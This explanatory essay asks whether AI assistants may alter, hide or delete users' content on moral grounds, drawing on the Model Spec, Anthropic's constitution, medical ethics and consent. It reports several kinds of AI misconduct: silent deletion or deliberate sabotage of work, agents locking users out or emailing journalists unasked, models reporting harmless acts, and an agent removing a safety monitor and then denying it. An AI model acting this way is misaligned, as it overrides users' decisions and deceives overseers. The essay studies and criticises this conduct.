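In August 2022 the journalist Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* on a father in San Francisco whose toddler had a painful swelling of the genitals. A nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation, and the father's phone automatically copied them to his Google account. Two days later Google disabled the account. Its software had flagged the pictures as possible abuse, and the company reported him to the authorities. He lost his email, his contacts, his pictures of his son's first years and his Google phone number. The notice referred only to "harmful content". He appealed and explained that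 the pictures were for a doctor, but Google refused. The police investigated, found that no crime had occurred and closed the case, but Google still did not restore the account. Hill also found a father in Houston with a very similar story.

This father had been given notice, a vague reason and an appeal. These did not help him much, because the notice did not identify the pictures and the people hearing the appeal did not accept his explanation.

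The mistake depended on the detection method. Companies can compare a picture's digital fingerprint, called a hash, with those of images that investigators have already identified. If they match, the picture is very probably one of those images. To find new images, Google also uses a classifier, a model that estimates what a picture shows. A classifier can recognise a naked child, but it can't tell from the pixels that a nurse asked for the photograph. Similarly, an assistant that makes a moral judgment about saved links can't tell from the links alone why the user saved them.

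Apple tried to avoid such mistakes. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would check photos against hashes of known abuse images before sending them to its iCloud storage. Nobody at Apple would look at an account until about 30 pictures had matched, and the company put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion a year. Critics objected less to the error rate than to the scanning itself. They argued that once phones could search for one list of forbidden images, a government could demand that Apple add others, such as protest posters. Apple suspended the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022. In a 2023 letter, it accepted the critics' main point, writing that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance".

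The objection is a prediction, and Apple might have resisted such demands. But the objection applies more strongly to an assistant that removes content on moral grounds. Apple planned to search for specific images on a list that outside organisations had compiled. A language model can search for anything someone can describe, so extending the search from gambling to protest would take one more sentence in the system prompt.

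### How many removals would be mistakes

Suppose that 20 of the 2,000 saved links deserve removal, and that an assistant judges both good and bad links correctly 95% of the time. It will flag 19 of the 20 bad links, but also 99 (5%) of the 1,980 good ones. If it removes everything it flags, about 84% of its 118 removals will be mistakes.

The result surprises people because 95% sounds accurate. But good links outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on the good links produces more flags than a high success rate on the bad ones. If *b* is the share of links that deserve removal and *a* is the judge's accuracy, the share of removals that are mistakes is

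(1 − b)(1 − a) / ((1 − b)(1 − a) + ba)

| Accuracy | Bad links removed | Good links removed | Removals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 198 | 92% |
| 95% | 19 | 99 | 84% |
| 99% | about 20 | about 20 | 50% |
| 99.9% | about 20 | about 2 | 9% |

An assistant that removed nothing would be wrong only about the 20 bad links, so it would be 99% accurate. If a developer reports that an assistant's moral judgments are 95% accurate, that assistant is therefore less accurate than one that leaves the folder alone.

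The figures are invented, and a defender of removal can fairly dispute them. If 200 links deserved removal, mistakes would fall to 32% of removals. An assistant that acted only when nearly certain might wrongly flag just one good link in 200 but miss half the bad ones. It would then remove ten bad links and about ten good ones, so half the removals would still be mistakes. Apple's approach of waiting for 30 matches would not help either. At a 5% error rate, a folder of 2,000 innocent links would produce about 100 flags, so every user with a folder that size would pass the threshold.

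The calculation understates the harm of mistaken removals because it assumes that each good link runs the same risk. A model is far more likely to misjudge a history of fascism than a recipe for lentil soup, so the mistakes would fall mainly on people with a good reason to keep material that looks bad, such as researchers who study radicalisation. The calculation also assumes there is a correct answer about which 20 links deserve removal, though two users might disagree about the hunting forum.

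At a mistake rate of 84%, or 99 wrong removals for every 19 right ones, removal does more good than harm only if leaving a bad link in place is more than five times as bad as losing a good one. That may be true on a platform, where thousands of people can see a post that moderators miss. It could even be true for a compulsive gambler, who might lose a month's rent on one betting site, but it seems unlikely for most people's bookmarks.

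The same judge is much less dangerous if it only makes suggestions. An assistant could show the user all 118 flagged links and remove only those the user picked, who would then spend a few minutes reading through the 99 mistakes instead of losing those links. Some users would lose patience with a list that was mostly wrong and press "delete all", so the assistant should leave every box unticked by default.

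## Declining to help and interfering with the user's content

An assistant that objects to part of a task can openly decline it and leave the user's content as it was. It *interferes* if it instead alters, hides, removes or secretly degrades something the user did not ask it to change. For example, a user who asks an assistant to sort 2,000 saved links loses a few minutes of help if it says it would rather not sort the gambling pages, but if it removes those pages while sorting, the user loses them and may never find out.

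### Half-done, badly done and skipped work

An assistant that does only part of a task is still declining, rather than interfering, if it tells the user which part it left undone. For example, it might sort 1,900 links and report that it left 100 gambling pages where they were. But if it has already emptied the old folders when it reaches the gambling pages and stops, it leaves the user's collection in neither the old order nor the new one, even if it is honest about what it did. An assistant that might object should read through the list before it moves anything, or put everything back when it stops.

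Doing a task badly on purpose is interference. Suppose a user asks for a debate speech defending hunting, and the assistant leaves out the strongest arguments but presents the speech as its best work. The user may lose the debate without knowing why, or conclude that hunting has no better defence. If the assistant instead told the user that it would write only a short outline, it would be declining part of the task.

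An assistant that skips some links without saying so also interferes with the user's content, though this case is harder to classify because the skipped links stay where they were. The user believes that the assistant has sorted everything, so they may delete the old folder, and the gambling pages with it. Even if they keep it, they will look for the pages in the new folders and not find them, so the assistant has in effect hidden them, which is easier to repair than a deletion.

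An assistant that falsely blames a technical fault ("these pages wouldn't load") causes similar trouble. The user learns that the job is incomplete, but may throw away pages that work.

A practical test is whether the user can tell from the report what the assistant did and didn't do, and can finish the job as easily as if the assistant had never started.

### Conscientious objection in medicine

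Doctors, nurses and pharmacists have argued about open refusal for decades, mostly over abortion, contraception and assisted dying. Britain's Abortion Act 1967 lets people with a conscientious objection refuse to take part in an abortion, unless it is necessary to save the woman's life or to prevent grave permanent injury. In a 2008 article, the philosopher Dan Brock described a "conventional compromise" under which professionals may refuse a service if they tell the patient that it exists and refer the patient to a willing colleague, and if the referral does not burden the patient unreasonably.

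Many doctors accept these duties. Farr Curlin and colleagues surveyed 1,144 American doctors for a 2007 article and found that 86% thought a doctor who objects to a procedure must still present all the options, and 71% thought the doctor must refer the patient to someone who doesn't object. Britain's General Medical Council also tells doctors who refuse a procedure not to imply disapproval of the patient's choices.

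A case from Wisconsin shows the difference between refusing and obstructing. In 2002 the pharmacist Neil Noesen refused to refill a student's prescription for contraceptives. When she went to another pharmacy, he refused to transfer the prescription. The state's pharmacy board reprimanded him, and an appeals court upheld the reprimand in 2008. The board required him to tell employers in advance what he would not do and how patients would get their medicine, but it did not require him to dispense contraceptives. An assistant that deletes a user's gambling pages, or locks the folder until the user changes their mind, resembles Noesen refusing to transfer the prescription.

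The law also limits people's right to object to work that is only remotely connected to what they oppose. Two Scottish midwives who supervised a labour ward claimed a right not to delegate or oversee work connected with abortions. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court held that the Abortion Act protects only people who take part in a "hands-on" capacity. By that standard, an assistant that objected to gambling would have a much better case for refusing to place a bet than for refusing to sort a list that includes a betting site.

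Critics attack the compromise from both sides. Julian Savulescu, a philosopher with medical training, argued in 2006 that people who won't provide legal and beneficial care should not be doctors, because a patient's treatment should not depend on the values of the doctor on duty. Some religious doctors object to the duty of referral, which they think makes them complicit in the care they refuse to provide. In 2019 an appeals court in Ontario rejected a challenge by Christian doctors' groups to a rule requiring referral.

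The usual defence of conscientious objection is that forcing people to act against their deepest convictions damages their moral integrity. Whether an AI system has any integrity to damage is an open question, and a developer cannot assume that it does. Savulescu's criticism is stronger against an assistant than against a doctor, because an assistant's refusal burdens the user and may protect nobody's conscience. The remaining justification is the developer's own wish not to contribute to something wrong, which is a reasonable ground for refusing to help with a fraud but a weak one for refusing to alphabetise somebody's bookmarks.

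On the other hand, declining usually inconveniences the user only slightly. Most people can sort 100 links by hand, whereas patients can't perform their own surgery. But a blind user may rely on an assistant to read their mail aloud. If it declines to read a letter from a casino, the user can't get at the letter even though it is still in the inbox, and it may contain confirmation that they have closed their account. Declining then has much the same effect as hiding the letter, so the assistant needs a far better reason to decline and should at least name another program that will read it.

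### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models, covers both refusing to help and interfering with a user's content. OpenAI first published it in May 2024 and released the eighth edition on 29 October 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the latest versions.

The October 2025 edition stated the ban on moral enforcement most plainly. OpenAI told its models to pursue only goals that follow from their instructions, and specifically not to act "as an enforcer of laws or morality", giving whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. A second rule required the model to stay within the scope it had agreed with the user, without exception, even if going beyond it seemed to be in the user's best interest. The first rule excludes hiding gambling pages on the grounds that gambling is wrong, and the second excludes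 hiding them for the user's own good, which together cover most of the reasons an assistant might have.

OpenAI allowed the model to push back politely against a request that seemed bad for the user, as a conscientious employee might, but expected it to respect the user's final decision. For example, if a user was having trouble with a colleague, the model could suggest ways to approach the colleague but must never message them on its own initiative.

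The October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec organises its rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says OpenAI made this change because, as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

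That leaves room for moral interventions. An assistant that looks beyond a user's words to their intentions might infer that someone who complains about debts "really" wants the betting sites removed. In passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone really wants is substituting its own judgment, "risking paternalism or worse". For example, the model may point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

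In one of the new examples, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI counts it as a violation either to place the order straight away, which ignores the earlier request, or to refuse flatly, which takes that request too far. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding. It could ask the same question of a recovering gambler who asks to reopen a betting page.

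The new edition also warns models not to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture, and not to make unfounded claims about what they have saved, deleted or forgotten. Under this rule, an assistant that had skipped the gambling pages could not report that it had sorted everything. Mowshowitz notes another addition, which forbids the model to get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly, so an assistant barred from deleting a page may not ask another agent to delete it.

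### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. If OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In the paper's example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and a reply that first asks the user to justify selling tobacco breaks the rules.

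Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a division of authority in which the company writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work subject to both. Setting the boundaries takes moral judgment, but that doesn't defeat OpenAI's argument. A company can refuse to help with bomb-making without forming a view on every user's hobbies. An assistant would need such a view to clean up a private folder on moral grounds.

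Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, finds the new edition similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice, and thinks most of the line edits are improvements. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model how to handle difficult cases. The lava cake example may be one of the better ones, since both wrong answers are tempting.

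He also regrets a change to the rule on side effects, which are consequences of an action beyond the task, such as deleted files. Until October, the rule was at the "root" level, which no user or developer can override. It is now at the "user" level, so a user can lift it with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz cites an assessment by Anthropic's model Claude Opus that the change makes no practical difference, because of what users could already authorise.

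The change seems right in principle for a person's own files, because the user should be able to decide how much risk to accept. But an assistant could read a careless "do whatever you need to" as permission to delete things. OpenAI partly addresses this by requiring explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user significantly more than the request naturally implies. A general instruction to tidy up would not meet that requirement.

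### Anthropic's rules

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic stresses that the constitution explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them, and that its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour through training.

The two companies mostly agree on these questions. Under the constitution, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own affairs. It should also care about their long-term wellbeing, but without paternalism or moralising, which the constitution treats as disrespectful. Claude may voice concerns about a choice but should then generally respect it.

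The constitution explicitly allows conscientious objection. Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but it must make clear that it isn't helping. It may not deliberately give a worse answer while implying that it is doing its best. These rules settle the cases of the weak speech and the skipped links. Anthropic also wants Claude's objections to aim at not taking part rather than at steering the outcome. An assistant can decline to take part by leaving the gambling pages alone, but if it deletes them, it is trying to control what the user does next.

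The companies differ more on reporting wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic accepts in principle that a model could be justified in reporting severe misconduct without permission once it had exhausted other options. For now it wants Claude to rule this out, because it thinks Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could be very harmful, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. These reasons will weaken if models improve and institutions adapt. OpenAI's argument, that no company should decide moral questions for everyone, would apply equally to a model with excellent judgment. Users who want lasting assurance that an assistant will not report them would therefore find OpenAI's reasoning more reassuring, although either company can rewrite its document at any time.

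Users can also check an assistant against a set of rules more easily than against a description of good character. Someone whose links have disappeared can point to the rule on agreed scope, but it is harder to prove that an assistant has been disrespectful. The constitution's approach may cover situations nobody thought to write a rule for. But Askell and colleagues wrote it for Anthropic's general-access models, and some models that the company builds for specialised uses don't fully fit it.

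### How closely models follow the rules

Both companies acknowledge that their models depart from these documents. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports OpenAI's test of how far its models depart from the Spec. The researchers wrote 596 short conversations covering 225 specific requirements of the Spec. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7.

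| Model | Responses that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The newest model on the list broke the rules in about one response in eight. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such requests occur. The highest-scoring model also graded the responses. The researchers compared its verdicts with human labels on a sample of responses, which makes favouritism towards its own responses less likely but doesn't rule it out.

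The test provides little evidence about interference with a user's files, because it covers only text conversations with simple, everyday requests. OpenAI uses separate internal tests for agents, which can move and delete things. The results also date from March 2026, before the latest revision, and OpenAI has released several newer models since.

OpenAI gives several reasons for the shortfall. Training can lag behind a revision of the Spec, cannot cover every situation, and sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. Moral interventions could well arise in this last way, if a model trained to refuse harmful requests began to treat files that look harmful as something it should deal with.

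*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) mentions that, a week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. This was not a moral intervention in anyone's files, but it is another reason not to rely on an agent's own report of what it did.

### Agents that take moral action unasked

Researchers have tested whether agents act on moral judgments without instructions, mostly by staging misconduct at an invented company. Anthropic reported such results in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4. Testers gave the model access to a command line, showed it serious wrongdoing by its users, and told it in the system prompt to take initiative. The model frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or bulk-emailing evidence to journalists and the police.

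*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes agents more or less likely to whistleblow, defined as disclosing misconduct to outsiders, such as a regulator, without the user's instruction or knowledge. The researchers built varied, realistic scenarios in which an agent comes across apparent misconduct while doing an assigned job.

How often agents reported someone varied widely between model families. A system prompt encouraging the agent to act morally raised the rate substantially. More complex tasks lowered it, as did additional tools and a detailed workflow, which gave the agent more obvious alternatives to reporting. The researchers also checked whether the agents seemed to recognise that they were being tested, since that could distort the results, and found less sign of it than in comparable earlier work.

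The system prompt's effect matters most for ordinary products. A company that adds a line about acting with integrity may only want a polite, truthful assistant, but could end up with one that is more likely to act against its users. Sorting a long list of links in fixed steps seems like the kind of task that makes such behavior less frequent.

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another through simulated conversations and tasks. In a pilot with 14 models, some tried to report an organisation for supposed wrongdoing that was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggested that the models were responding more to the pattern of a familiar story than to any actual harm.

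This is perhaps the most troubling of these results for users with unusual files. A historian's folder of extremist pamphlets fits a familiar story about a terrorist. If models react to that pattern, making them more morally sensitive would produce more false accusations unless they also got better at judging the facts.

In all of these experiments, researchers staged misconduct and looked for reports or other dramatic action. None tested whether an agent would remove a gambling page without saying so while tidying a folder. The results show that some models will act on a moral judgment without permission, but not how often an assistant would do so with someone's bookmarks. A model that often reports fraud would not necessarily censor hobbies often, because fraud has victims and most models have learnt to treat it as serious.

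### Limits that users do not know about

A developer can also conceal a refusal. In June 2026 Anthropic faced a dispute over Claude Fable 5, which limited its help with certain requests about AI development. Anthropic had not told users about this. Complaints of "sabotage" followed in November. Both disputes were about company policy on a type of request, not a model's disapproval of something a user had saved. They are therefore not examples of moral intervention, but they raise the same question about openness with users.

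A company may have good reasons to limit what its model will do, and even to keep the exact criteria private so that people can't easily get around them, but it can still tell users when a limit has applied. Users who know this can take the work elsewhere. A programmer who unknowingly receives a deliberately weakened answer may spend days looking for a mistake in their own code, or conclude that a sound method doesn't work.

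Secrecy also casts doubt on answers that nobody has weakened. If a model fails at 5% of requests for ordinary reasons, and its developer secretly weakens another 0.1% of its answers, only about one poor answer in 50 is deliberate. But users who learn of the practice can't tell which one it is, so they have some reason to suspect every failure. The developer, in turn, can't easily disprove a false accusation that it sabotaged an answer.

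The same reasoning applies to an assistant with moral objections. If it openly declines to sort the gambling pages, the user can still trust the rest of its work. But a user who knows that it skips things silently has to check all 2,000 links, which may take as much work as sorting them without help.

### Serious harm to other people

Most arguments against interference assume that the user's content mainly affects the user. That assumption fails for images of child abuse, a stalker's file on a victim, or plans for an attack. Mill's defence of liberty allows society to prevent harm to others, so the objections to paternalism don't apply in these cases. OpenAI's new value of care extends to people who merely appear in a task, according to 日本時事新聞. An assistant should decline to help in such cases. Whether it should do more depends on what would protect the victim.

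Deleting images of child sexual abuse is often the wrong response. American law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it, and since 2024 it has also required them to preserve what they report for a year. Investigators use such images to identify children and arrest abusers, so an assistant that quietly deleted them from a user's folder could destroy evidence and leave a child with the abuser.

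In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that gives approved organisations a score for how likely an image is to show abuse. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) says that the scores help trained reviewers decide what to look at first, and that the organisations remain responsible for any decision or report. The case of the father who lost his Google account over photographs for a doctor shows why reviewers need to consider the context as well as the image. Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) adds that ChatGPT now issues warnings and temporarily pauses access to interrupt harmful behaviour. Pausing an account goes further than declining a single request, but the person knows about it and their files aren't altered.

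A stalker's file is a harder case than abuse images, because no similar law requires anyone to report it. If a user asks an assistant to organise notes on a woman's address, car, working hours and gym visits, the assistant should refuse, and it should especially refuse to fill in missing details. Deleting the notes would do little to protect her, since the user has read them and can write them again.

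An assistant that deletes a file because it looks like a stalker's notes could harm a victim of stalking. Police often advise victims to keep a record of every incident, and that record may contain the same kind of information as a stalker's notes, such as a name, a number plate, and a list of times and places. Deleting it would destroy the victim's evidence. Declining to help would also be a hurtful mistake, but the victim would still have the record.

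When a user is planning an attack, the best argument for doing more than declining to help comes from psychotherapy. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. The therapist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, for instance by warning her or telling the police.

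The ruling supports breaking a confidence to save a life, but not tampering with the patient's belongings. It also depends on a trained professional who has met the patient and is accountable for the decision. An assistant may see only a document, and a plan for an attack can look much like a chapter of a thriller.

OpenAI's procedure divides the work similarly. The 2025 Spec barred the model from reporting anyone on its own initiative, but stated that automated monitoring looks for possible policy violations. After human review, the company may refer a case to the police if there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm. The procedure reduces users' privacy, because strangers may read their conversations, but it leaves the decision to people who can ask questions and be held accountable.

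Human review matters because attackers are far rarer than objectionable links, so false flags would outnumber correct ones by even more. If one user in a million is planning an attack, a model that classifies users' files correctly 99.9% of the time will flag about 1,000 innocent people for every attacker it finds. A model that acts on its own will delete those people's files or report them, whereas most of them will never learn they were flagged if reviewers read the material first.

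A defender of intervention can still point to cases where declining isn't enough. For example, an assistant might discover that a user has scheduled a program to shut down a hospital's ventilators in ten minutes, and be unable to reach anyone. If the assistant were certain of the facts, disabling the program would surely be right. A strict ban on interference would then let people die, and supporters of the ban should admit this. They reply that an assistant can hardly ever be certain, and that someone who wanted to turn it against its user would invent exactly this kind of emergency. Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, the model should default to inaction when two of its highest rules conflict.

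If a developer allowed such an exception, it would matter a great deal which action the assistant could take. Suspending the program and immediately alerting a person would stop the attack just as well as deleting the program. The user could restart the program if it turned out to be a routine maintenance script that the assistant had misread, and the police would still have the evidence if the attack was real.

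## What consent an assistant needs, and when it should not act

An assistant that objects to something in a user's folder has time to ask about it, except in rare emergencies. Whether it needs to ask depends on what the user has already agreed to. Users can agree in several ways, some of which give an assistant far less permission than others.

### Five kinds of consent

Consent can permit an act that would otherwise wrong someone. For example, a surgeon's incision would be an assault if the patient had not agreed to it. Consent normally has this effect only if the person understands what they are agreeing to and is free to refuse.

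A user gives *explicit consent* by asking for a specific change or approving one, for example by saying "delete the gambling pages". This permits the assistant to remove the links to those pages, whatever anyone thinks of gambling. But the consent covers only what the user meant, which probably doesn't include the page for blocking a betting account. The assistant should therefore show the user a list of the links it plans to remove before deleting any of them.

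*Standing consent* is permission that a user gives in advance for a whole class of actions and can withdraw. "Whenever I save a betting site, delete it" permits removal, but such an instruction can stay in force after the mood that prompted it has passed. The assistant also has to apply it to pages the user never considered, such as one for a charity raffle. It should therefore act only in clear cases, report what it removes, and occasionally remind the user that the instruction still applies.

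*Implied consent* is agreement that others can reasonably infer from what a person does. A patient who rolls up a sleeve for a nurse holding a syringe has agreed to an injection, because both understand the gesture. No gesture is commonly understood to mean "remove what you disapprove of". A user who complains about gambling debts has given the assistant a reason to ask about the betting pages, but hasn't agreed to have them removed. Similarly, OpenAI's Model Spec lets context alone change a model's tone or format, but requires an explicit instruction to change defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity, so that users can see the shift. A moral filter changes what users see at least as much as a loss of objectivity would.

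*Hypothetical consent* is what a person would agree to if asked. Doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious patient. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in the 1970s that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all, not even a weak one. Doctors have little else to go on in an emergency, but an assistant can ask its user. The idea is also easy to abuse. Someone who considers gambling a sin may believe that any fully informed person would give it up, and could then claim everybody's hypothetical consent to deleting pages about it.

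*After-the-fact consent* is approval a user gives after the assistant has made a change. A user may be pleased to learn that the assistant removed the betting pages, but it still acted without permission. Gerald Dworkin described parental paternalism in 1972 as a wager that the child will later see the wisdom of the restriction. That wager is easier to justify with a small child, who can't yet judge the matter, than with an adult, who can. Users also can't approve a change they don't know about. People's moral ratings moved towards a chatbot's after one short conversation, so the intervention itself may produce the approval.

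### Terms of service and "tidy my links"

An assistant's terms of service might let the developer "remove content we consider harmful", but a user who clicks "accept" may not have noticed that clause. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network whose terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Nearly all the students agreed to the terms, and 98% missed the clause.

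The clause is poor evidence that anyone agreed to moral sorting, though it might protect the developer from a lawsuit, since courts often enforce terms that customers had a fair chance to read. Most people expect terms of service to ban spam and illegal material, but few would expect them to cover a lawful hunting forum in a private folder. "Harmful" is also so vague that even a user who read the clause could not know what they were accepting.

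European data protection law sets a better standard for consent to the use of personal data. A company must keep its request for consent clearly separate from other matters, cannot rely on silence or pre-ticked boxes, and must make consent as easy to withdraw as to give. A developer could meet this standard with a switch marked "Hide betting sites" that is off until the user turns it on. If the developer expects few users to turn it on, it can hardly claim that they all agreed to have betting sites hidden when they accepted the terms.

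An assistant asked to "tidy my links" has to work out what the request covers. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec tells models to assume that a user who makes an ambiguous request wants roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. OpenAI's examples of misunderstanding a task include deleting every file after a user says "clean up my desktop". In another example, a user asks the model to unsubscribe them from newsletters they don't read and to delete old promotional emails. The model should offer to show the list of newsletters first, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. If a model should check before deleting promotional emails that the user *asked* it to delete, a request to tidy cannot cover deleting pages for a reason the user never mentioned.

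OpenAI also tells models to assume, without evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for kindness, truth and human flourishing. This default is a poor reason to remove the gambling pages, even if a developer argues that such a user would be glad to lose them. OpenAI says the default must never override even implicit instructions, and saving a page is evidence that the user wanted it.

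The request covers grouping pages by subject, which involves some judgment. It covers making a folder called "Gambling" but not one called "Vices".

For longer jobs, OpenAI wants the model and the user to agree on which goals the model may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. The agreement should also have a time limit, after which the model stops until the user confirms a new agreement. An agreement for the saved links could let the assistant create folders and merge duplicates until six o'clock, but require it to ask before deleting anything else.

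### The gambler who asks to be blocked

Suppose a recovering gambler tells an assistant on Sunday to hide all betting pages and keep them hidden "even if I beg", then asks for them back on Friday night. Homer's Odysseus made a similar arrangement. He had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them, and told the crew to tighten the ropes if he asked to be released. Philosophers call this *self-binding*, and Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) is the best-known study of it.

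A gambler who asks an assistant on Sunday to block gambling pages may object to the block by Friday. The block isn't paternalistic at first, because the gambler asked for it. If withdrawing consent always ended the block immediately, it would fail when the gambler needed it. But if the gambler could never withdraw consent, a decision made one Sunday would bind someone who might have recovered years ago, or who now needs the pages for a job.

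Sunday's decision deserves more weight in some ways. The gambler made it calmly, foresaw Friday's request and gave instructions about it. But people can also make resolutions in a passing fit of guilt or under pressure from a spouse, and the gambler has to live with the block on Friday. The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about such conflicts in the 1980s, doubted that outsiders could always tell which of the two selves was the real person.

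Gambling schemes avoid that question with time limits. People who sign up to GAMSTOP, which blocks them from licensed betting sites in Great Britain, choose a period such as six months or five years and can't cancel it early. When the period ends, they have to ask for their access back and wait another 24 hours. In Missouri, people who put themselves on the casino exclusion list were at first banned for life, but the state later let them apply to leave it after five years.

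An assistant could do something similar by letting the gambler choose a delay, perhaps 48 hours, when setting up the block. If the gambler asked on Friday night to lift the block and still wanted the pages on Sunday night, the assistant would treat this as a change of mind and restore them. This would let the gambler withdraw consent, but not on impulse. OpenAI's approach to the lava cake, asking whether the user wants to make a deliberate exception, suits a looser resolution but would be too weak for someone who specifically asked the assistant not to give in.

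The user must choose how long the delay lasts, because a developer who extended it for the user's own good would again be acting paternalistically. The assistant should hide the links rather than delete them, so that they can be restored. It also needs a way to check who set up the block, since a controlling partner with the user's password could use the same feature.

Some people want arrangements that bind them to an earlier choice. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered customers of a Philippine bank a savings account that stayed locked until a date or balance the customer had chosen. About 28% accepted, and after a year average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account than in a control group. But most customers declined the account, so a developer has no basis for assuming that a typical user wants an assistant to bind them.

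### Filters, advisors and agents that users choose

Users may also want moral help that is less drastic than a block. Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, proposed an AI that would monitor conditions that affect a person's moral decisions, point out their biases and advise them based on their own values. They argued that it would preserve moral variety, because each user would supply different values, and that it would increase autonomy by helping people overcome their psychological limitations.

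Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, developed the idea. They start from someone who wants to recycle an empty cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin will go. People fail by their own standards because they lack information, because prejudice and emotion distort their judgment, or because their will is weak. An artificial moral advisor would mainly help with the first two. It would work roughly as follows:

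1. The user states some moral criteria, or answers questions from which the software works them out.
2. The software gathers the facts that matter under those criteria.
3. It ranks the available options by how well they meet the criteria.
4. The user decides what to do.

The advisor's advice is always conditional: if these are your principles, you ought to choose this restaurant. A user who cares about animal welfare could have it sort 60 saved restaurants so that those with free-range meat come first. A user who simply wants to be a good Catholic could choose a version set up by Catholic experts. In both cases the user chooses the moral standard, which answers most of the objections to a developer's ranking.

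Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal keeps some outside control by having a panel of experts install basic moral filters, so that the software would not, for example, advise on killing or stealing. They compare these filters to the rules that liberal societies already enforce on everyone. Few users would object to a filter against advice on murder, but if the experts counted copying books as stealing, the software could refuse to help with the pirated-book links, whatever the user thought about copyright. The user would still have the links, because the software would only refuse advice.

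steveharing1's *Bouncer* describes a browser extension of the same name for X. Users type a topic in plain language, such as "crypto" or "rage politics", and a language model hides matching posts as they appear. The model can run on the user's own computer, so the filter doesn't have to send what the user reads to a company. Since "rage politics" is partly a moral category, Bouncer intervenes on moral grounds. Users explicitly consent to the category but not to each decision about a post, and they can't easily check those decisions because the posts are hidden.

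Whoever controls the software can still override the user's choices. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish *platform agents*, which serve the company that runs them, from *agent advocates*, which users control and which act only in users' interests. They expect platform agents to be the default, because the large companies already have the users, data and money. Such agents could shape what people read, express approval or disapproval of their tastes, and enforce company rules by preventing people from breaking them. An agent advocate could run on the user's hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, where the user could see what it did. To make this possible, Kapoor and colleagues call for public access to computing power and independent models, open technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out rival agents.

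They concede that nobody knows how to make an agent reliably loyal, that a company which builds advocates may later change course, and that many people will prefer the convenience of a platform's agent. User control also doesn't rule out paternalism. An agent that acts only in its user's *interests* might decide that it should delete the betting pages for the user's own good. To prevent this, an advocate has to follow the user's decisions as well as serve their interests.

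### Self-deception and narrowed views

People who choose their own moral standards may choose ones that suit them. A user who cheats on expenses could tell an AI advisor that only violence counts as wrong, and it would not flag the cheating. Giubilini and Savulescu admit that, apart from the basic filters, the software would work equally well for a saint and a psychopath. They also acknowledge that users would judge the advice by the same criteria they had entered, so advice based on bad criteria would still look good to them.

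They answer that consistent advice will sometimes be unwelcome. An assistant may tell a user who claims to be a strict utilitarian that they should give away most of their income. The user would then have to give more or admit that they aren't a strict utilitarian. This is a good reply for people who don't follow the demanding principles they state, but it doesn't help with someone whose principles are as lax as their conduct.

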